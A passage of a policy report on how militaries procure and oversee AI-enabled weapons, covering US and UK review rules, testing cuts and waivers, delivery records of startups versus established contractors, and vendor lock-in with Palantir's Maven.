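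The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand. Other weapons fall under the directive but do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people
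- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, under the same condition
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

If a soldier steers the startup's drone all the way to its target, it falls outside the directive. If the drone flies itself to a vehicle that the soldier has selected, as Neros's can, it is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. If it searches an area after losing contact and chooses a vehicle itself, it does need the review. All three versions could use the same hardware, so a software update could move a drone from one category to another.

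Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

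The military office that wants the weapon has to show these officials that it will stay within the area and time the commander set or, if it can't, will end the engagement or get further instructions before continuing. The office also has to show that the design makes failures unlikely and limits their consequences, and that operators will be properly trained. Most of the technical evidence has to come from the supplier. A startup may have no military sponsor that can make this case. It may also have finished the drone at its own expense before the DoD considered buying it, in which case the review before development comes too late to influence the design.

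It is hard to know how much of an obstacle this review has been. A DoD spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo it (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review, and found later DoD statements more ambiguous. The department still discloses little about which weapons have undergone review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

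On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the DoD to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the DoD does not appear to have published a new version. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the whole chain of software that leads to an attack, which would cover targeting tools that run far from any drone.

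A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal objects that a directive is easy to change because the executive can revise or waive it without Congress. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate draft of the 2027 defence bill would have put some of the directive's testing rules into law. The House draft mostly told the DoD to update the directive and gave fewer specifics, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

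### The weapons review

Lawyers still have to review a weapon that falls outside Directive 3000.09. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party, but its policy requires a legal review of every weapon the DoD intends to acquire.

The reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. The last question is easy to answer for a rifle, but for a drone that selects vehicles itself, the answer depends on its error rate, where the army will use it, and how well its operators understand its limits. The law of war sets no maximum error rate, so lawyers have to judge whether the drone performs well enough for a particular use. They may conclude that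 it is lawful against columns of armoured vehicles in a desert but not in a town.

The supplier therefore has to describe the intended use, the training data, the known failures and the test results for each environment. A startup may have none of this in a form that a lawyer can use, and may hesitate to disclose how its model works. Few young companies employ anyone who knows the law of war. Established contractors have been through many such reviews, though mostly for weapons whose behaviour did not depend on training data.

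Some tools may never undergo legal review. Goussac and Boulanin note that Article 36 does not define "new" or "weapons, means and methods of warfare". Software that only lists vehicles for an analyst might not count as a weapon, means or method of warfare, even if soldiers attack most of what it lists. Ukraine reportedly requires a legal and ethical review of products that Brave1 funds or markets, but has released few details about the process. Its digital ministry has also said it does not intend to propose rules for AI in defence, because it does not want to slow innovation.

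### When an update reopens the checks

If the enemy starts using a new camouflage net, the startup may have to retrain its model. Retraining changes many of the model's internal values at once, so the new version may recognise the net but also mistake more buses for armoured vehicles. It is uncertain how far the old version's clean flights apply to the new one, and the size of the update is a poor guide.

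Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after such changes, to confirm that critical safety features have not been weakened. The Army can do much of this testing quickly if it keeps a set of scenes that the supplier has never seen. It can run the old and new versions on these scenes and examine each scene that only the old version got right, which may take only a night. It can then use a limited number of flights to check whether the update works on the actual drone. If the update adds a new kind of target or changes what the drone does when it loses contact, the Army should repeat full operational tests.

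States may also have to repeat the legal review. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company and a reserve officer in the German armed forces, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that they must do so when a system changes beyond a certain threshold. The article does not set that threshold, but a contract could do so by listing triggers, such as a new target type, a new operating environment or a higher error rate on civilian vehicles.

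Some buyers want software that can change during a mission. The DoD's Swarm Forge project, which holds trials of drone swarms, asked for "in-field learning" that can adjust confidence thresholds and types of target during operations, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'*. Testers would have to try the whole range of settings, or the developer would have to lock the untested ones. The project aims to have swarms ready for military units within 90 days. Startups that update their products every week suit this timetable, but each update takes up testers' time.

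### Britain's rules on dependable AI

The British defence ministry's rulebook, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), has applied since November 2024 to all defence projects that include AI, regardless of how autonomous the system is. It would therefore cover the startup's original vehicle-spotting tool, which needs no senior review in the United States. Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I, which obliges it to carry out the legal review for weapons.

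The American and British standards for human control are worded similarly. The American one is "appropriate levels of human judgment", while Britain's JSP 936 requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. An engineer can't tell from either phrase how many seconds an operator needs to stop an attack. British suppliers should expect to show how people will supervise the system, how reliable it is, who is responsible for it, and what they have done about bias and other harms.

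Every command in the UK Ministry of Defence has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI to make sure the command has suitable procedures. The ministry has also had an outside AI Ethics Advisory Panel since 2021, according to its *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025*. The panel can challenge a policy but can only advise. The senior officers work for the same commands that want the technology, which gives them influence over projects but limits their independence.

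Britain's most useful idea for startups may be the AI Model Arena, which the ministry launched as a pilot in November 2025 with Advai, a British AI company. It tests suppliers' models against common benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A small company could get credible evidence about its models without building its own test centre, and officials could compare those models directly with a prime contractor's. The Arena evaluates only models, so the ministry still has to test the drone that carries one. Goussac and Boulanin also find that Britain's faster procurement model does not explain how the country's commitments on responsible AI fit in.

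### Fewer testers and a board for waivers

The United States has reduced its capacity for independent testing while buying more AI. In late May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to about 45 and end its contractor support. The DoD called much of the work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Less than six months earlier, the office had published a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous weapons.

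Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 went further. It lists ATOs, test and evaluation, and contracting processes among the "blockers" to faster adoption, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive such requirements. The board cannot waive requirements set by Congress, but Directive 3000.09, the ATO process and the American weapons review rest largely on the DoD's own policies.

Hegseth argued in a speech that month that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Palantir's Sankar blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the rush to military AI. Palantir has a commercial interest in speed, but soldiers who wait for a better drone are also at risk, and jamming may change so much before testers finish their report that the trial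 is nearly worthless. Repeating the same security assessment for each network delays a weapon without making it much safer.

Counter-drone weapons are a good example, because a base under drone attack may have no other defence. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding these weapons.

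Tillipman's *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026) disputes that the DoD must give up oversight to gain speed. By letting officials waive basic checks, the DoD's strategy makes minimum standards negotiable. It also makes "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying AI without defining it or giving contracting officers a way to assess it. Tillipman's central point is that deciding well which test to skip takes experience, and the DoD has been losing experienced procurement officials through retirements, buyouts and layoffs. Officials are therefore gaining power to waive checks while fewer of them have the experience to use it wisely.

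Evidence from October 2026 supports the point about staff. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, auditors surveyed officials on ten of the DoD's 378 reported AI projects, including some for automatic target recognition. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements did not match the DoD's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects, some at an early stage, cannot represent the whole department, but they show that the checks were uneven even without a waiver.

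Tillipman does not show that a waiver has led to a failure, and such evidence would strengthen the case against the board. But the DoD could save time without dropping tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, and that the DoD could speed up its own programmes by doing this more. A waiver is easiest to defend when it removes a duplicate check, has an expiry date, and leaves a written record of who accepted the risk. If the only other tests are the developer's own, the waiver is much harder to defend.

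Startups stand to gain the most from waivers, since they have the least money to survive a delay. But waivers may hurt good new companies in the long run, because an army with no independent results has to rely on reputation and sales presentations, which favour well-known suppliers.

### Writing the criteria into the call

Goussac and Boulanin's advice to write testable requirements before inviting bids also applies to safety and legality. They recommend that states publish what they expect from all suppliers of military AI, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, required documents and test methods. They also want governments to discuss these practices internationally. Common expectations would particularly help startups that cannot afford to prepare a different file for each ally.

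In a Lieber Institute article, Allenhöfer proposes using such requirements to choose the winning bidder. To enter the competition, companies would have to meet criteria for compliance with the law of war that officials can verify. Other qualities, such as robustness or the ability to trace a decision, would earn points, giving companies that had invested in them a better chance of winning. The contract would require the supplier to accept later reviews and make any changes that result.

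Neither proposal includes evidence that such criteria have changed a weapon's design. Officials also cannot turn the whole law of war into product features, because much of it depends on who orders an attack and where. But prize competitions give a reason to expect the criteria to have some effect, since entrants build whatever scores well. Swarm Forge asked for "minimal operator intervention", so entrants had a clear reason to add autonomy. Its call also promised "meaningful human command", which is much harder to measure.

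A contest for the startup's drone could score both speed and restraint. For example, the Army could prepare 300 scenes, half with one military vehicle each and half with only buses, ambulances and tractors.

| Criterion | Condition of entry to the final ranking | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying an order to break off | Success in all of 60 trials | None |
| Documents for the weapons review | Complete before the final | None |
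| Attacks on civilian vehicles | No more than 3 in 150 scenes | −5 each |
| Hits on military vehicles | None | +1 each |
| Logs that let testers reconstruct decisions | Basic log required | Up to +10 for quality |

One firm's drone hits 140 military vehicles and attacks six civilian ones. A rival's drone hits 126 military vehicles and attacks one civilian one. If only hits counted, the first drone would win by 14 points. After deductions for attacks on civilian vehicles, it scores 110 and the rival's scores 121, before the points for logs are added. The first drone would also be disqualified for exceeding the limit of three such attacks.

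The deduction implies that attacking one civilian vehicle is as bad as missing five military ones. Commanders and lawyers have to make that judgment, and they should publish it before firms start to build. But the scenes should stay secret, or firms will train their models on them.

A contest of this size can reject dangerous entries and rank the rest, but even the winner would still need to pass the later tests. A system that made one mistaken attack in 150 scenes could still have a true error rate of about 3 percent, and one that obeyed all 60 orders could still have a failure rate of 5 percent.

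Which firms can compete will depend largely on who pays for the evidence. If the Army requires every applicant to submit a complete safety file, prime contractors will have a large advantage. If the Army builds the test scenes, runs the trials and gives each firm its results, startups get independent test data they could not have afforded. The lawyers can also begin their review before the Army chooses a winner.

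## Judging delivered systems from startups and established contractors

Once soldiers have a system, an army can compare what the supplier promised with what arrived. It can check how long delivery took, how the cost compared with the plan, how the system performed in trials or combat, and how its faults were found. On the public record, startups and other new suppliers have delivered products to soldiers sooner, though often unfinished or in smaller numbers than the DoD wanted. Established contractors' largest programmes have run years late and billions of dollars over their estimates. But the two groups have rarely done the same job, so these records do not show which would do it better.

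### Replicator's missing drones

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous drones and other uncrewed systems within two years. Asia Times put its initial funding at $1 billion. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* explains that Replicator relied on existing legal powers and partnerships with commercial firms, rather than a traditional weapons programme, to get products to troops faster.

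The DoD missed the target by a wide margin. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), said in August 2025 that the team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and suggested that there were "thousands more on contract". The Congressional Research Service also put the number in the hundreds, according to Responsible Statecraft. The exact figure is classified, but if "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, the DoD fielded less than half the minimum needed to meet its goal.

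Part of the problem was technical. Responsible Statecraft cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found glitches in the systems and difficulty integrating them. The DoD moved Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which was still working on integration in 2026 through the Orchestrator contest.

Replicator's supporters argued that its more important purpose was to change how the DoD buys and fields new technology, and that it had done so (The Washington Times, 2025). This claim is hard to test, although the first Drone Dominance suppliers later delivered more than 13,000 simpler drones in just over five months.

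Replicator is also a poor test of startups because its suppliers included both young and established companies. The DoD chose two drones from Anduril and one from Performance Drone Works, another young company, as well as the Switchblade 600 from AeroVironment, which was founded in 1971 and had sold small drones to US forces for decades. The public figures do not show which of these companies delivered on time.

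### Drone boats and attack drones

Some of the most serious reported failures in 2025 involved uncrewed boats. Reuters reported in August that one drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California and another had run into it, flown over its deck and landed back in the water. Two young companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and rescuers pulled its captain from the sea.

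Reuters attributed both accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error. The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment. DIU then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, an established contractor that supplied software to control some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The boats that crashed were built by two startups, but the project also depended on L3Harris's software, and the public evidence is too limited to divide the blame.

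The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software had failed in another Navy test in May. Sailors warned afterwards of safety violations and a possible loss of life. The newspaper also reported that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after the drones crashed and missed their targets. The DoD had chosen a drone from the same family for Replicator.

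Anduril replied that such setbacks are a normal part of weapons development and do not point to fundamental flaws in its technology. That is a reasonable defence of a failed test, since testing is meant to find faults while they are cheap to fix, but a weaker defence of a drone that soldiers were already using in a war. But Russian jamming has also defeated weapons from established contractors, so the experience in Ukraine would be more informative if someone had compared the Altius with other attack drones at the same time and place.

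### The Army's command network

Much more is known about Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army's new battlefield network, which combines information from soldiers, sensors and vehicles for commanders. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril $99.6 million to deliver a prototype to the 4th Infantry Division in less than a year, according to Defense News' *Anduril wins $100M deal to build US Army's next-gen C2 ecosystem* (2025). The team included Palantir and Microsoft.

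On 5 September the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk". Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reported the memo for Reuters after Breaking Defense obtained it. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did, so a spy with one stolen account might have read everything undetected.

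The network also ran other companies' applications whose security the Army had not checked. One had 25 high-severity weaknesses in its code, and three others each had more than 200 weaknesses that still needed assessment. Automated scans usually flag many weaknesses that an attacker could not exploit, so these counts are less worrying than the lack of access controls and logs, which any network that handles secrets needs.

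The Army and the companies, including Anduril, said that the memo was out of date. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters that the memo was part of a process for "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities". Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army had dealt with several of the risks. According to *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, Particle.news' automated summary of the coverage, Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Garciga reportedly said that the teams had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks, but that one application still needed work.

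If so, the speed of the repairs counts in the suppliers' favour, but everyone who vouched for the repairs had an interest in the programme. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that Army leaders have since said that cybersecurity shaped the network from the beginning, and that they excluded vendors who could not meet its security requirements. Excluding those vendors is a sensible reform, but the first claim is hard to reconcile with Chiulli's memo.

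Soldiers have since tested the network much harder. In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division used it across a large training area under simulated cyber and electronic attack. In July about 10,000 of the division's soldiers used it in the Mojave Desert for ten days. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that front-line troops liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications, but had frequent connection problems and could not see all the data they needed in some applications. Equipment overheated, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the network "ready, but not done".

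The Army is expanding the network anyway. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that Anduril won a five-year deal in October, with a ceiling of $1.8 billion, to bring the network to more units. It had gone from a prototype contract to a large order in less than 15 months.

Nobody can yet say whether the Army's network is on budget. GAO found in *Army Modernization* (2026) that the Army needed better schedule and cost information before it expanded the network. The Army wants to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, and requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal 2026 alone, but it has no estimate of the network's full lifetime cost to compare spending with, according to MeriTalk.

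### The F-35 upgrade

Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter shows what can go wrong when an established contractor updates software on a complex aircraft. The Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) upgrade gives the jet new main computers, memory and cockpit displays. Block 4, a larger package of new weapons and sensors, depends on TR-3.

TR-3 was supposed to cost $712 million when the DoD awarded the work in 2018. It has since needed another $1.14 billion, according to The Edge Singapore, for a total of about $1.85 billion, 2.6 times the original price. It is also about three years late. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) puts Block 4 more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years behind schedule, even though the DoD plans to drop some of the promised capabilities.

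New aircraft were also delayed. Lockheed Martin delivered 110 F-35s in 2024, all of them late, according to Allison's *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (2026). The average delay was 238 days, up from 61 the year before. GAO found that over several years the DoD had paid the makers of the aircraft and its engine hundreds of millions of dollars in incentives, partly to encourage on-time delivery, and kept paying as deliveries got later.

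For a year the DoD refused to accept new F-35s. It began accepting them again in July 2024 with a reduced version of the software, which switched off some combat functions already available on older jets. By the end of September 2025 it had received 158 jets with the new TR-3 computers, none ready for combat, according to *F-35 Lightning II*, an assessment by the DoD's independent test office (DOT&E). Testers considered the latest TR-3 software unsuitable for formal operational tests, although at that stage it only had to reproduce the old computers' functions on the new ones.

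Updates for the older jets were also late and had defects. The developers had planned three iterations of one software version and needed at least 13. It was due to reach the squadrons in March 2023 but was not ready for dedicated testing until September 2025. During that last year testers filed 17 deficiency reports, six of them in the most severe category, and many concerned functions that had worked before the update. An update can therefore damage working functions in conventional software as well as in a retrained AI model.

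Lockheed Martin told Defense One (2025) that it had finished designing, building and testing the hardware and software that support the TR-3 contract. That can be true while the jets remain unready for combat, because a contractor can complete the work in a contract without giving pilots a useful aircraft. F-35s flew missions over Iran in 2026, so the programme has produced a working fighter even though its upgrades did not arrive on time.

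Software was only one reason F-35s were so often unavailable. The share of time that the jets could perform all their missions fell from 38 percent in fiscal 2021 to 25 percent in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Air Force officials blamed part of the latest fall on new jets waiting for software, but also cited corrosion and scarce parts, as Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports.

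### A control system for GPS satellites

Another established contractor, Raytheon (now part of RTX), has been developing the Next Generation Operational Control System, new ground software to control the military's GPS satellites. By late 2025 the system had been in development for more than 13 years and had cost over $7 billion. The Air Force's acquisition chief then recommended cancelling it, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), and as of March 2026 the DoD had not decided whether to do so.

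GAO had found in 2019 that the trouble was partly due to developers not acting on feedback from the people who would operate the software, and that the list of unresolved issues kept growing. The Army's command network has at least avoided that mistake, because soldiers have used it throughout its development.

This is one of the worst cases, but long delays are common. GAO's assessment covers 75 major programmes, which are expected to take just over 12 years on average from their start to a first usable capability. That average excludes six programmes so late that they have no new date yet.

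### Comparing the records

The table sets the four measures side by side for the programmes with the best public evidence.

| | Replicator | Army command network | F-35 TR-3 upgrade | GPS control system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | New and established | Mostly new, led by Anduril | Lockheed Martin and subcontractors | RTX |
| Time to delivery | Less than half the target by the deadline | With soldiers within months; full fielding planned by 2032 | About three years late | More than 13 years in development |
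| Cost against plan | Unclear | No full estimate to compare with | 2.6 times the original price | Over $7 billion spent before a proposal to cancel |
| Performance | Glitches and poor integration | Useful, with connection and heat problems | No combat-ready jets by September 2025 | Developers could not overcome its problems |
| How faults came to light | Press reports and officials' remarks | Leaked memo, press visits and a GAO audit | Public audits and test reports | Public audits |

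New suppliers look considerably faster than established contractors, but the two groups' schedules start at different stages of development. When the Army signed its contract with Anduril, the company had already spent years developing Lattice, the software at the centre of the network. The schedule for a major programme normally starts before engineers have designed the product. To compare development speed fairly, the Army would have to count Anduril's earlier years, though a commander who only wants to know how soon a system will arrive can ignore them.

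The products also differ greatly in complexity. A small attack drone flies once and carries nobody. An F-35 has to keep a pilot alive for thousands of hours, work with dozens of weapons and remain hard to detect. Each change to its software can affect many other functions, so testers have to repeat far more tests. The Army's network is closer to the F-35 in complexity, with more than 40 applications that have to work together. A new supplier's security problems were also most visible there.

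Technical maturity may matter more than the type of company. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a fast-track process between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and many of them struggled to deliver anything usable. The F-15EX fighter, made by the established contractor Boeing, entered with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. Startups often offer existing products, which would make the companies look fast even if their engineers were no better than Boeing's.

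Private funding hides some of the startups' failures. If a company's drone crashes on its own range before the DoD buys one, taxpayers lose nothing, which is a real advantage for the buyer, but no auditor records the crash. Startups' records therefore omit many early failures that would count as delays and extra costs in a government-funded programme. A comparison of delivered systems also leaves out the companies that failed completely, because they never delivered anything.

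#### Who gets to see the faults

Auditors have examined established programmes for much longer. Congress has required a GAO review of the F-35 every year since 2005, whereas the first public evidence about the Army network's security came from a leak. Suppose that a startup's product and a prime's product each have 100 faults. If auditors publish 60 of the prime's and reporters discover only five of the startup's, the prime's product will seem to have 12 times as many faults. The five will probably include the most dramatic ones, because few newspapers would report a missing log file unless someone had called the system "very high risk". The startup's product may therefore seem to have fewer but more serious faults, although the two products are equally bad.

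Press reports are also harder to check when there is no public document behind them. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades 'Stagnated' as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (March 2026) applied the test office's description of software as mostly "unusable" to TR-3, but the office's published text uses it for the older jets' software. Readers could correct this mistake because they had the text, but they have no such text for the drone-boat accidents.

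Established programmes' advantage in openness is shrinking. The DoD let GAO publish only the title of its 2026 F-35 report, saying the report contained "Controlled Unclassified Information", a label for sensitive but not secret material. Lawmakers on the defence committees still received it, according to South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time in over* (2026). The latest public GAO figures on Block 4 are therefore from 2025, and Lockheed Martin may have improved or fallen further behind since.

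The test office has also removed its past reports from public view. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a picture of US weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This is a legitimate concern about detailed test data, but it does not explain why the public cannot know how late a programme is. The office also oversees fewer weapons now. It has removed 90 of the 173 programmes that were on its list in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some had ended or merged with other programmes, but officials decided that others no longer needed oversight.

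### What a fair comparison would need

No published study appears to compare similar products from startups and established contractors from development through to use. Howell and colleagues studied only small companies, and GAO compares weapon programmes with good commercial practice but does not group the programmes by type of supplier.

The Army came close to a matched comparison with its command network. While Anduril's team worked with the 4th Infantry Division, Lockheed Martin led another team that built a parallel version for the 25th. After ten months of exercises with both, the Army chose Anduril in June 2026 to lead the common data layer, which lets all the applications share information. It announced the decision in *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Lockheed Martin will still install and adapt the network for the 25th Infantry Division, but it must use Anduril's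 data layer.

This is the best piece of evidence in a new supplier's favour, because the Army had experience of both versions when it chose, but it is only one contest. One division trained mainly in Colorado and the other across the Pacific, so the two versions faced different distances, weather and radio conditions. Each team also included several other companies. The Army's announcement contains no scores for speed, reliability, security or cost, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anduril won clearly or narrowly, or whether Lockheed Martin's version had the same security faults.

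Attack drones would be easier to compare. The DoD bought AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 and Anduril's Altius-600 for Replicator, so it could fly equal numbers of both, with the same operators and against the same targets and jamming. It could publish how many drones each company delivered on time, what it paid per drone, and how many crashed or hit the wrong target. The companies would have to disclose when development began and how much private money they had spent. The DoD would learn more about AeroVironment and Anduril than about established and new suppliers in general, so it would need to repeat the comparison with other products.

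The Air Force has another opportunity to compare suppliers because it has paid both Anduril and General Atomics, an established drone maker, to build prototypes of uncrewed fighters. In each case the DoD should choose the measures before the trials start and include products it later cancels. Otherwise officials could pick measures that favour the supplier they already prefer, and the worst failures would again be missing from the record.

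## Keeping control and accountability after the award

An army can compare two suppliers, or drop the worse one, only if it can see what their systems do after delivery. It can take apart a truck it owns to inspect it, but it may only rent its AI. The supplier then keeps the model and some of the records and can change the product at any time, so the army's control depends mostly on the contract.

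### One mistake and three organisations

Suppose a frontier developer trains a model that interprets images, an integrator builds the model into a targeting platform, and an artillery brigade uses the platform. The platform lists a bus as a rocket launcher, and the brigade fires on the bus. An investigator needs six things to find out why and prevent a repeat, and any of them can get lost between the developer and the brigade.

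The logs and test data come first. Good logs record which image the model received, its output and confidence, which version was running, and who approved the strike. But the developer's servers may delete requests after a few weeks, and the platform may record only the final list of targets. Test data would show whether the model had made this mistake before. The developer may have tested the model and the integrator may have tested the platform, without anyone testing the two together on images like the brigade's.

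*Notice of model changes* matters because the developer may have released a new version the night before without the brigade knowing. The developer would have told its customer, the integrator, but the integrator may have thought the change too small to mention.

If the army wants to know whether another model would have recognised the bus, it needs *rights to data and interfaces*. An interface is the documented way for one program to exchange data with another. The army probably owns its images, but the integrator may own the format in which the platform stores them, and may charge for connecting a rival's model.

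If the integrator offers a better model, the army also needs price information. The two companies usually keep the developer's price secret, so the army can't tell how much of the quote is the integrator's profit.

*Incident reports* might have prevented the strike if another customer had already found that the same version confused buses with launchers. But the developer has no contract with the brigade and may have told only the integrator about the problem.

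Finally, one named official needs both the power to switch the system off and the duty to explain any failure. Otherwise, the developer can blame the integrator for using a general-purpose model to find targets, the integrator can blame the model, and the brigade can point out that headquarters approved the platform, and they may all be partly right.

Flow-down clauses solve part of the problem by requiring a prime contractor to repeat the government's terms in its subcontracts. They work when the prime contractor has more bargaining power than the subcontractor. A startup that builds on a frontier model has little power to set terms for the model's developer, so the military may have to get those commitments from the developer directly.

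### Who owns Maven

The Maven Smart System has the same structure on a much larger scale. It stores data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and its tools turn that data into targeting recommendations. Some of these tools are language models from outside companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), taxpayers paid for Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Palantir was already selling data-analysis software when it joined the project, and public sources do not show how much of Maven's cost it paid itself.

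A licence gives the military access for a limited period. In 2024 the DoD signed a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

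Allies are buying Maven too. Poland signed a contract for it on 27 November to support military decision-making, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). It will pay about $300 million for five years' access, according to *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026).

A shared platform should help these forces exchange information. But each new user makes Maven harder to leave, because more staff have trained on it and more procedures depend on it. When a licence ends, the military may also have no usable copy of the labels, the links between records, or the history of who decided what, unless the contract provides for one.

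Toh and Mullins therefore want the government to rebuild its own ability to run military AI, starting with the data systems. They accept that this would be expensive and inefficient at first, and would still let the military buy commercial products. Their proposal is more realistic for data than for frontier models.

### Replacing a model and replacing the platform

To replace a model inside a platform like Maven, engineers have to find every function that depends on the old model. They then get the new model approved for the classified network. They also rewrite the instructions that the platform sends it, because two models can respond differently to the same words. Testers compare the two models on the same past cases, and users have to learn the new model's typical mistakes. It is safest to switch one function at a time and keep the old model available in case the new one does worse.

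The dispute with Anthropic forced the DoD to replace Claude across its classified systems, and most of the work had moved to other models by September. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the DoD had found an adequate replacement, but the reports of difficulty they cite date from March. The switch therefore seems to have been slow but feasible, though the new models may be better or worse at the work.

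The DoD could replace Claude inside Maven without replacing Maven. Several companies supply models for the department's classified networks, but only Palantir supplies the Maven platform. Vendor lock-in is therefore a greater danger with the platform than with the models inside it.

A buyer can estimate what lock-in costs. Let R be a rival's annual price for an equally good product, S the one-off cost of moving to it, and T the number of years the buyer would use it. A buyer that considers only money will stay with its current supplier until the annual price exceeds:

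P = R + S/T

Suppose a ministry pays $60 million a year, about what Poland will pay for Maven, and a rival offers an equally good platform for $45 million. If moving costs $100 million and the ministry would use the new platform for five years, P is $65 million. The current supplier could raise its price by $5 million before the ministry would gain by leaving. Now suppose the original contract guarantees data export and open interfaces, which reduces the cost of moving to $25 million. P falls to $50 million, and the ministry should either leave or demand a discount of at least $10 million a year, so exit terms can save money even if the ministry never uses them.

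### The memo on funding Palantir

On 4 August 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, signed a one-page memo, "Funding Palantir". He told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir's services until the end of March 2027, at most about $31 million a month, and to look for funding options until the end of 2028. *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he did not name the products or the budgets that would pay for them.

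The stated purpose was to help the DoD and its prime contractors understand delays in making and maintaining munitions, so the money is probably separate from Maven. The DoD has requested more than $1.5 billion for Maven in its fiscal 2027 budget.

An unnamed DoD official told Vincent that the department routinely issues such memos for many companies, but declined to give other examples. The contracts that follow may well specify products, prices and tests, but an overseer can check almost nothing from the memo alone, because nobody can judge whether $243.9 million is a fair price for unnamed services. Much of the information about Palantir's prices and military work is reportedly classified, so the public may not learn later whether the price was fair.

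### What the buyer knows about the price

When several companies compete, their offers give the buyer a fair idea of what a product should cost. A buyer with only one possible supplier has to ask about the supplier's costs or what other customers pay.

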